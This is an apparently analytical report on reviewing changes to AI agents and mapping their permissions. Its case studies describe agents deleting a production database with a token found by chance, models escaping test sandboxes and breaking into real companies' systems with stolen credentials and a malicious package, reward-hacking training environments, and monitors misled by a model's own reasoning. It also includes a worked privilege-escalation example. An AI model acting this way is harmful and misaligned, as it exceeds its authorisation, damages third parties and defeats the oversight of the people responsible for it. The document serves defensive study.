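| Can a safeguard fail with a new result? | Yes. If the check for repeated requests fails, the company pays twice instead of getting two drafts | Probably not |
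| Does a fixed limit change? | Yes. The limit on unapproved payments goes from zero to $200 each | No |
| Does the company need a new way to show the agent is safe? | Yes. It used to count how often staff corrected a draft | Possibly, if the new model recognises the old tests |

The refund release gets eight yeses, but it obviously needed a review anyway. The questions are more useful for the model swap, which adds no tools or permissions. The answer to the first two is "unknown", so a team that must give a written basis for "no" has to run the tests or ask for approval.

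The questions also show that a fixed standard depends on the other ways of reviewing a change. The company has to measure the agent's behaviour to tell whether failures will become more frequent, and it has to try to list new types of failure before it can rule them out. The standard determines when somebody has to do this work and who has to accept the result.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

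Asking for permission each time is slow, so regulators have found ways to approve a whole class of changes at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the modifications it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a modification that follows it without a new submission. If a modification fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can't use the plan to release it.

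A plan for the refund agent might allow a new model version under three conditions: wrong refunds do not rise significantly on 3,000 past cases, no reply discloses another customer's data, and the new version handles 10% of traffic for two weeks. The plan would not cover a higher refund limit. Setting these conditions in advance removes most of the approval delay and prevents the team from moving the pass mark after seeing the results. However, the plan covers only what its writers expected.

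The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after an AI system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

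Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find this line hard to apply to an agent whose behaviour drifts while it runs, because some adaptation is normal and nobody decides to modify the system. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace the drift. They advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

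The Act would probably not require a new assessment of the refund agent. Nannini and colleagues classify customer service agents as high-risk only if they are part of credit or insurance decisions, although other duties apply, such as transparency and data protection. An agent that can pay out unlimited sums may therefore not need an assessment that is required for one that ranks job applicants. That makes sense for a law about people's rights, but a company that used the legal category to decide what to review would overlook its own potential losses.

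The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, SP 800-53, is more general. Its control CM-4, security impact analysis, requires an organisation to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it. CM-3 requires the organisation to review each controlled change, approve or reject it and keep a record. The organisation decides which types of change are controlled, so it could leave out prompts. A useful enhancement to CM-4 is to verify after the change that the affected controls still work. For the refund agent,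 somebody would try to issue a $201 refund on the first morning and confirm that the payment system rejects it.

### Triggers for agents

OpenAI's August 2026 guide comes close to a fixed standard for AI agents. It recommends a new review when an agent's tools, data access, autonomy or environment expand. It also recommends an "expansion gate", in which a company documents credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions and which sensitive actions need approval before it extends the agent's reach.

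The most useful trigger is an update that adds a write action to a read-only connector. Suppose the refund agent uses a courier's connector to look up deliveries, and the courier adds a function for redirecting parcels. The company has changed nothing and doesn't know about the update. If the harness offers the model every function that the connector lists, a stranger can now email the agent and ask it to redirect someone else's parcel.

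OpenAI's remedy is to keep a register of approved capabilities, with an owner and an expected effect for each, and to block a new action until the owner has reviewed it. The harness can compare the connector's current list with the register each time it starts, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether an update is minor. It should compare the descriptions too, because the model reads them when it chooses a tool, and a supplier could rewrite one without adding any function.

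OpenAI also wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A manager might approve "courier connector, version 4" without thinking, but would probably hesitate to approve "the agent can change the delivery address of any customer's parcel".

OpenAI's list leaves out prompts as well as model versions, and a company using it should add both. After three changes made its coding agent worse in the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of tests, separately for each model, on every change to the agent's system prompt, however small. Testing every edit is practical when the standard consists mostly of automated tests, though it would be impractical if each edit needed a meeting.

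### What reviewers catch and what they miss

There is little evidence about people who approve changes, and the best-known recent case is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's retail website had four severe failures in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", linked to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

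Amazon said the reports of new approval requirements were false. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) is sceptical, noting that Amazon had published a similar correction about its coding tool Kiro three weeks earlier.

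The public record doesn't settle whether the sign-off rule existed, and nobody has published results from it, so the case can't show that sign-off works. It does show that what triggers sign-off matters. If Amazon's account is right, a rule covering AI-written code would have missed the incident, because a person made the mistake after reading bad advice. Amazon also says its systems let the error have a wider effect than they should have. A rule based on what a change can affect would have applied regardless of who or what wrote the change.

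Sign-off also takes time from the people best able to judge a change. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, and it quotes an employee who called the growing workload untenable. A senior engineer with twice as many changes to read will probably read each one less carefully.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that keeping a human in the loop isn't necessarily the gold standard. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports his argument that a person who has to approve an agent's actions repeatedly does it well at first, then acceptably, and soon poorly. Brandwine compares this to an emergency room, where new staff run to every alarm, but experienced staff have learned that most alarms are false and eventually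 ignore a real one.

Brandwine argues from comparison, and Hembree notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, which customers can use more if no person has to approve each step. Still, the results of the experiment that Anthropic described support Brandwine's point, because the paid testers missed more of the dangerous commands as a session went on.

But Brandwine is describing people who approve actions, not changes. The support staff check 2,000 replies a day, while the people who approve changes to the refund agent might see four proposals a month and have an afternoon for each. Fatigue is a much weaker objection at that rate. It becomes a stronger one if the company has 50 agents and edits each one's prompt twice a week, because a single reviewer would then get a new proposal every 24 minutes of a 40-hour week.

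Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end" as an alternative. Every agent has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and that person answers for the result. Narrow permissions and automatic guardrails replace human approval of each step. This gives an agent's owner a reason to be careful. It also avoids what IBM, according to Hembree, calls "liability laundering", which presumably means blaming a reviewer for something they had no real chance of catching. But the owner is usually also the person who wants the change, and they answer for a loss only after it has happened.

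### A month-long freeze at Anthropic

Anthropic's experience with its training environments is better evidence, because the company describes both what a strict review found and how its reviewers failed. A training environment is a practice task with automatic scoring, and a model learns by attempting many of them. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them and filter or fix the problems. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each flag.

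In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It wrote a specification that every environment and reward must meet, rebuilt its review process and required each repaired environment to pass a new certification before models could train on it again. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for faults that ranged from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. The full review found these faults after earlier case-by-case checks had missed them. Anthropic doesn't report how many faults the new review missed.

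Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This extends the fixed standard to reviewers, since their impression that something looks fine is no better a reason than the same impression from the person who wants the change.

An Anthropic experiment suggests what can happen when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flaw. Anthropic knowingly trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to get a high score, and it would also tamper with its scoring. None of the comparison models behaved as badly. A careless reviewer might let through only a few flawed environments, far fewer than 80, so the experiment is better evidence of the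 kind of harm than of its likely size.

### Reviews by AI models

AI reviewers don't get bored and have become much better at reviewing code, but like people, they can fail when they lack information. One bug in Anthropic's coding agent repeatedly deleted the model's record of its earlier reasoning. It passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later reran its review tool on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to the other code it needed for context, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

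This is a single bug, and Anthropic already knew it was there. The result doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound changes, and both models are now out of date. Reviewers will still need context beyond the edited code, though. The bug lay where three parts of the system met, so a reviewer who read only the edit had little chance of seeing it. Anthropic responded by letting its review tool read additional code repositories.

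For the refund release, the reviewer would need to see both the new prompt and how the payment system handles repeated requests. The company should also avoid relying on the same model to write and approve a change, because whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to overlook that mistake.

### The cost of waiting

Manual review delays changes even when it catches errors. Strategize Your Career's *Scaling Software Engineering with AI* describes an engineer joining an Amazon team that froze updates weeks in advance, compiled checklists by hand and collected approvals from several leaders. The engineer thought this gave everyone a false sense of security, because people make mistakes when they read long checklists. Forsgren, Humble and Kim similarly found in surveys of software teams, reported in *Accelerate* (2018), that approval by an outside manager or board was correlated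 with slower delivery but not with fewer failed changes.

That finding seriously weakens the case for having a committee approve every release. It is only a correlation, and companies with riskier systems may be more likely to have such committees, but a large safety benefit should still have shown up in the data. The usual reply is that most changes should never go to a committee. If the standard consists of automated tests and limits set in advance, as in the FDA's plans, a routine change can be released the same day, and reviewers can spend their time on the few changes that give the agent more authority or fail a test.

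Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. If the refund agent is overpaying customers by $1,000 a day and the correction takes five days to approve, the delay costs the company $5,000. The standard should therefore let anyone on duty lower a limit or switch off a tool at once, with a review afterwards, but require approval before a limit is raised or a tool is restored. US nuclear rules similarly let operators depart from their licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public.

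### Splitting a change, and changes that add up

Any threshold tempts people to stay just below it. Suppose the company requires approval only for increases of more than 10% in the refund limit. A team that starts with a limit of $20 could pass $200 with 25 increases of 10%, none of which needs approval. A team could also split the refund release into separate requests for a new model, a reply function and a refund tool, and send each to a different reviewer. Each reviewer might approve a part that looks harmless, and nobody would examine the combined agent.

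A company can prevent most of this by comparing every proposal with the last version that went through a full review, rather than with the most recent one. The second 10% increase then counts as 21% and needs approval. Related requests can go to one reviewer, who considers their combined effect. The team can still release the parts one at a time, which makes a fault easier to trace.

Small changes can add up unintentionally under the nuclear rule, because it treats changes that a plant has already evaluated as part of the baseline for the next one. The rule once depended on whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) records that its staff proposed dropping that term and allowing minimal increases in risk. For an accident's consequences, "minimal" could mean up to 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline.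 If each change used its full 10% of the remaining gap, seven changes would use up more than half of the original gap, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

Advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained at the time that nobody had properly justified the 10% figure, though both the staff and the industry accepted it. They also wanted a clearer account of how incremental changes would be managed. The lack of justification matters less than it may seem, because any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary and it is still better for someone other than the applicant to choose it.

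The NRC may now adopt numerical limits. In July 2026, it proposed in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* to let plants use calculated risk to show that an increase in risk is minimal. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the figures. A single change must add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core, and the total probability must stay below 10⁻⁴. A plant that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵ could make about 160 changes at the single-change limit before reaching the limit on the total, and its risk would then be five times as high. The plant would also have to keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection.

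The company can't calculate risks this small for the refund agent because it doesn't have decades of failure records. But it can borrow the idea of limiting the total added risk. It might decide that all changes since the last full review may together add at most two wrong refunds a day, and hold a full review every six months even if nobody has proposed a large change.

### Changes that nobody proposes

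An approval rule applies only when someone submits a change, but an agent can also change through a supplier's update or its own memory. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, therefore suggests that teams replace their record of changes with a system that detects them. Iyer evaluates this proposal on invented scenarios rather than real teams, but the problem is real. A study that Iyer cites found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023 without notice to users.

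The refund company could build a simple detector from things it already needs. Each night it would run the same few hundred cases, compare the list of tools with the register, check which model had answered and look for new notes in the agent's memory. If anything had changed, the harness could send replies and refunds back to staff until a person had reviewed the difference. A few hundred cases would reveal only large shifts in behaviour, so the $5,000 daily cap would have to limit the damage from small ones.

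## Do the permissions granted show the worst case?

The $5,000 daily cap protects the company only if the agent can't raise the cap or pay by another route. People who favour limits would check this by tracing everything the agent can reach on a map of its permissions. Critics answer that agents keep ending up with authority nobody meant to give them, so the worst case is larger than the map shows.

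Part of the disagreement comes from the word "permissions", which can mean the access a company believes it has granted or the access other systems actually allow. If the payment system would accept a request from the agent to raise the cap, the agent can raise it, even if the company has no record of granting that permission.

### Five escalation paths

The best-known escalation path is the confused deputy, named after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own system folder, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output,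 and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using.

The code that wrote the debugging output became incorrect when the engineers added the licence, although nobody had edited it. Hardy points out that somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice this. The refund release creates the same problem. Suppose a man asks the agent for the invoice for order 8123, which belongs to his former wife. He has no right to see it, but the agent can open any invoice, and after the release no member of staff will notice that the names differ.

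Goel describes the same problem inside companies, where an employee asks an agent with company-wide credentials for files that the employee can't open. One remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, which lets the agent use only the rights of the person it is working for. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The mail system could attach to each case a capability that opens only that customer's records, so the request for order 8123 would fail.

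An agent can also find a credential by chance. For example, a developer testing the refund release might leave an administrator's key in a settings file on the agent's server. If the payment system then refuses a request, the agent could find the key while looking for the reason and use it to try again. In Goel's experiment with GPT-5.1, the agent accessed secrets left in its environment in all ten unprotected runs. No agent used an administrator's credential in the 288 runs described earlier, but those agents never came across it.

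A token may allow more than is stated on its label. For example, the company might give the refund agent a mail token labelled "send replies" that also allows it to create forwarding rules. A reviewer who read only the label would approve the token, even though anyone directing the agent could use it to have every customer email copied to an outside address.

An agent can also exceed its own permissions by delegating. The refund agent can't pay more than $200, but it may pass difficult cases to a finance agent with a limit of $5,000. If the finance agent treats these cases as already approved, the refund agent's real limit is $5,000.

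Finally, an agent can escalate through a chain of calls that are each permitted but together produce a result nobody authorised. Chu considers this kind of harm typical of agents. Suppose the refund agent may open new cases and refund up to $200 on each. A customer wants $1,000 back for a television, so the agent opens five cases and pays $200 on each. The payment system checks that each call is permitted, but nothing checks whether anyone authorised a $1,000 refund.

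A complete and accurate map would show the stray key, the forwarding rules and the finance agent. It would be less useful for the television, because an arrow from the agent to the payment system doesn't show how several payments add up. The television case needs a limit per order.

### The access matrix and the safety question

Computer scientists have studied since the 1970s whether you can tell from a set of permissions what access could eventually result. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) uses an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a person or running program) and a column for each object (anything a subject can act on). Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object.

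| | Customer records | Refund limits |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | read | none |
| Finance manager | read | own, read, write |

The matrix changes when somebody runs a command. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. One command might let the owner of an object give any other subject the right to write to it. The finance manager could use it to let the refund agent change the refund limits.

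The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current matrix, could put a given right in a cell where it doesn't belong. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands. Their matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, rights record the symbols, and each command performs one step of the machine. The forbidden right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm for safety would solve the halting problem. Shi and colleagues used the halting problem in the same way against a universal checker for agents.

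The proof does not rule out an algorithm that works for one particular system, or even for a large class of systems. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems where each command performs a single operation, though they admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the original proof of how hard this simple case is, which shows that even specialists can misjudge how a few simple permissions interact.

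Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* states that the safety question stays undecidable if nothing can ever be deleted, but becomes decidable if, in addition, each command may test for only one right. Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, because the matrix then keeps its size and a program could in principle check all of its finitely many versions. A company therefore has a mathematical reason, besides the practical ones, not to let an agent create accounts, roles or keys.

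### A take-grant example

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, took a different approach in the same year. They fixed the rules by which rights can spread, and this made the safety question easy to answer. In their take-grant model, the system is a graph with an arrow wherever one node has rights over another. There are four rules:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that the node holds.
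- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give that node any right the subject holds.
- Create: a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights it holds.

A small example has four nodes. The subjects are the refund agent and a job runner that restarts failed tasks at night. The objects are a key folder and the payment system's refund limits. The job runner can take keys from the folder, and the folder contains a key that can write to the refund limits. Nothing connects the agent to the other three nodes.

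A developer now proposes that the agent use the job runner to retry failed refunds. The agent would write a script, and the runner would execute it with the runner's own keys. In the model, this gives the agent the take right over the runner.

| Step | Arrow added | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Agent → job runner: take | The developer adds it |
| 1 | Agent → key folder: take | The agent takes the runner's right over the folder |
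| 2 | Agent → refund limits: write | The agent takes the key's right from the folder |

After two steps the agent can raise its own $200 limit. The job runner's owner and the finance manager have done nothing, and nobody has edited the limits or the key. Bishop calls this theft because the agent gets the right without any of the right's original holders giving it away.

Bishop states a theorem with four conditions for a right to spread, so nobody has to find these steps by trial and error. Some node must already hold the right, and the folder does. Some subject must be able to collect it from there, and the runner can. The agent must be able to receive it, which it can because it is itself a subject. Finally, a suitable chain of take or grant arrows must join the agent to the subject that collects the right. Only this last condition fails before the change, and the change satisfies it. Testing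 all four takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so the company could test every dangerous right whenever somebody proposes a change.

The theorem also has a less obvious consequence. Between two subjects that cooperate, rights can travel along an arrow in either direction. Suppose the developer had done the reverse and let the job runner take rights from the agent, perhaps to collect its logs. The agent still has a route to the limits:

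1. The runner takes the right to write to the limits from the key folder.
2. The agent creates a new folder and has take and grant rights over it.
3. The runner takes the grant right over the new folder from the agent.
4. The runner grants the new folder the right to write to the limits.
5. The agent takes that right from the new folder.

In practice, the agent sets up a shared folder and the runner saves a key in it. This works only if the runner cooperates. A test that assumes every subject will cooperate is more reasonable for agents than for employees, because agents read instructions, and text in a log or a job description can persuade them to help.

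A company that uses the take-grant test to check only rights will miss information that spreads without them. If the refund agent copies a customer's address into a notes folder that a contractor reads, the contractor learns the address without gaining access to the customer records. Bishop covers this with separate rules. Another limit of the test is that many real permissions are narrower than "take". If the runner accepted only a case number and retried that one refund with its own key, the agent would gain no rights over the folder, and the developer could have the feature without the escalation.

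Bishop also distinguishes "safe" from "secure". A model is safe if no forbidden right can spread in it. A real system is secure only if its model is safe and the system works as the model describes. A company reviewing a change can avoid undecidability by choosing rules simple enough to check. It is harder to find out whether the arrows on the map match the keys, roles and network connections that exist. Several accidents in the past year happened because of such a mismatch.

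### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the sequence:

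1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing.
2. It found that two credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's software accepted the token and asked for no confirmation.
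5. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and the backups attached to it disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed it would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, though a wrong guess would fit what happened.

Accounts of the damage differ mainly because people wrote them at different times. Crane wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails while drivers arrived to collect cars. A machine-written summary dated 27 April, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant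 data loss". But on the same day, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer has all its data back. Most likely, PocketOS lost the use of its recent data for up to three days, which disrupted its customers, and then got it back.

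Accounts differ on whether the backups were deleted. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" elsewhere. Either way, PocketOS couldn't have counted on recovery. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told a customer whose volume had been deleted on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website.

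Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that this recovery period now covers both routes. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of backups and will reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens. Crane complains that every token had total power, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed and that the process for creating a token didn't make the right one obvious. The narrowest ordinary token he describes covers one project, or one environment within it. A token for managing the production site's domains could probably still have deleted the site's database, because the limits he lists restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows.

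The PocketOS incident supports both sides of the dispute over permissions. The harm was within the agent's real permissions, so a map based on what Railway would accept would have shown that the agent could delete the database and its backups. But nobody at PocketOS knew what those permissions were, and a map based on the token's purpose would have shown some broken web addresses as the worst case.

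Railway's 48-hour delay limits harm without anyone having to predict the cause, since it works equally well against a confused agent, a thief or a tired engineer. Testing was less useful. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying, "We have evals for this", but Railway's tests of its own agent wouldn't show what another company's agent might do with a stray token. With a threat list written for agents, such as OWASP's, somebody would have asked about misused credentials. A fixed approval standard would have helped only if it counted saving a token on a developer's machine as a change to the agent, because nobody altered the model, prompt or tools that afternoon.

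### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage involving Kiro, its AI coding agent. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon denies that AI was to blame. In its public reply, it said that "misconfigured access controls" briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also denies that a second event affected AWS,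 and later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true. In its reply, Amazon disputes the cause of the outage but doesn't mention the agent's reported decision to delete the environment. An overly broad role made the deletion possible and, if the report is right, the agent chose to do it. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but few would choose to make a repair that way. It is correct to call the overly broad permission a user error, but that doesn't show how often an agent would use such a permission badly.

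The phrase "broader than expected" should worry anyone who trusts a map of permissions, because it means that somebody at AWS, which sells the tools other companies use to manage roles, was mistaken about what a role allowed. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", which suggests that an hour spent listing threats might have been enough to find this one. Amazon responded with mandatory peer review for production access, which is separate from the disputed sign-off rule that Techzine and others reported in March. Peer review will help much more if the reviewer checks what a role can actually do than if they only read its name.

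### Anthropic's open test environments

AI developers' own tests provide the clearest examples of models having more access than assumed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs.

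In all six runs, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
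- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

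A later and fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026), widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, and the model then broke into other people's systems.

The assessment also withdraws the July account's claim that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, it had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

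On a map, the mistake was one missing arrow, from the test machine to the internet. Somebody could have found it by trying to open an outside web page from that machine, and Anthropic lists careful checking of internet access among the steps that could have prevented the incidents. But adding the arrow would not have shown the worst case in detail. Nobody drawing the map would have included a security company that automatically installs new packages and leaks its credentials in the process. An agent with an open internet connection can reach systems that strangers have left vulnerable by mistake. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of a refund agent that can write to any email address.

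Opus 4.7 also seems to have inferred its permissions from what it could reach. It reasoned that the real company was part of the exercise because the exercise's network could reach it. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. Giving an agent too much access therefore makes unauthorised actions possible, and may also lead the agent to think it should use that access.

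Anthropic tested what would have stopped the models by editing the transcripts and having the models continue from the edited point. Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%), but a banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When given a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if three of its own turns came after the reminder. A written limit can therefore have a large effect on behaviour but lose much of that effect within a few turns, which an enforced control doesn't.

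### The same permissions with different models

Anthropic also built two simulations of these situations and ran eight models through them. The first was an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and Anthropic counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The second was a set of ordinary coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

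| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The AI auditor that ran the scenarios was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and impossible tasks may be rare in practice. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model's reasoning also correctly treated something in the scenario as fake. Comparisons between models are more reliable, although Anthropic is cautious even about the models' exact order.

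These results are the best argument for measuring behaviour as well as mapping permissions. A permissions map would show the same worst case for all eight models, yet the rate of severe harm in the hacking exercise ranged from 12% to 82%. A company that replaced Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 would have doubled that rate without changing any permissions. Measurement can also miss harm. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but still caused severe harm in a third of the hacking runs, so a company that tested only for escapes would have thought it nearly harmless. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the problem in Mythos 5 either, because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

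Monitoring would have caught some of the incidents. Anthropic found that the classifier in its coding agent's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A fixed standard that accepts a monitor's approval as evidence should therefore specify what the monitor can read.

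### Evidence that would settle the question

At PocketOS, at Amazon and in Anthropic's tests, the agent used access that somebody wrongly believed did not exist. This supports the people who want to limit reach, provided they check what access exists instead of relying on labels. But three cases can't show how common such mismatches are, because an incident is more likely to make the news when it surprises somebody. Companies seldom publish cases in which an agent did harm through access that was already mapped, or in which an accurate map of access prevented harm.

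A better test would start with a large set of incidents, including dull ones, and reconstruct what the agent's credentials, roles and network connections allowed at the time of each. Researchers could then sort the harms into three groups: those they could have predicted from the company's own records, those they could have predicted only from the agent's actual permissions, and those that depended on an unknown software flaw or somebody else's mistake. If most harms fell into the second group, companies should focus on checking access. If many fell into the third, even a complete record of the agent's permissions would understate the worst case, and companies would need to limit the harm itself, for example with delayed deletion and separate accounts that hold little money.

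The refund company can run a small version of this before its release. A tester logs in to a copy of the agent's server, collects every key that a program there can read, and tries the most damaging call each key might allow against test accounts. The tester also tries to open an outside web page, raise the refund limit, create a mail forwarding rule and pay the same order through two cases. If an attempt succeeds when the map shows it should fail, the company should preferably remove the permission that allowed it, or else add the missing arrow to the map. The company should repeat the exercise after later changes, because the map won't include keys saved on the server since it was drawn.

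## Does a change affect only what it was meant to affect?

Even an accurate map of what the refund agent can reach doesn't show how the agent will behave after an edit. If an edit affects only what it was meant to affect, the company can review only the difference between the old and new versions. Otherwise, it has to test the whole agent again after every edit.

In 2015, before language models existed in their present form, Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that in machine learning "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They meant models that combine many inputs into a prediction. Suppose a shop uses price, account age and distance from the depot to score refund claims for fraud. If the courier starts reporting distances in kilometres, the next round of training may also change the weight the model gives to price.

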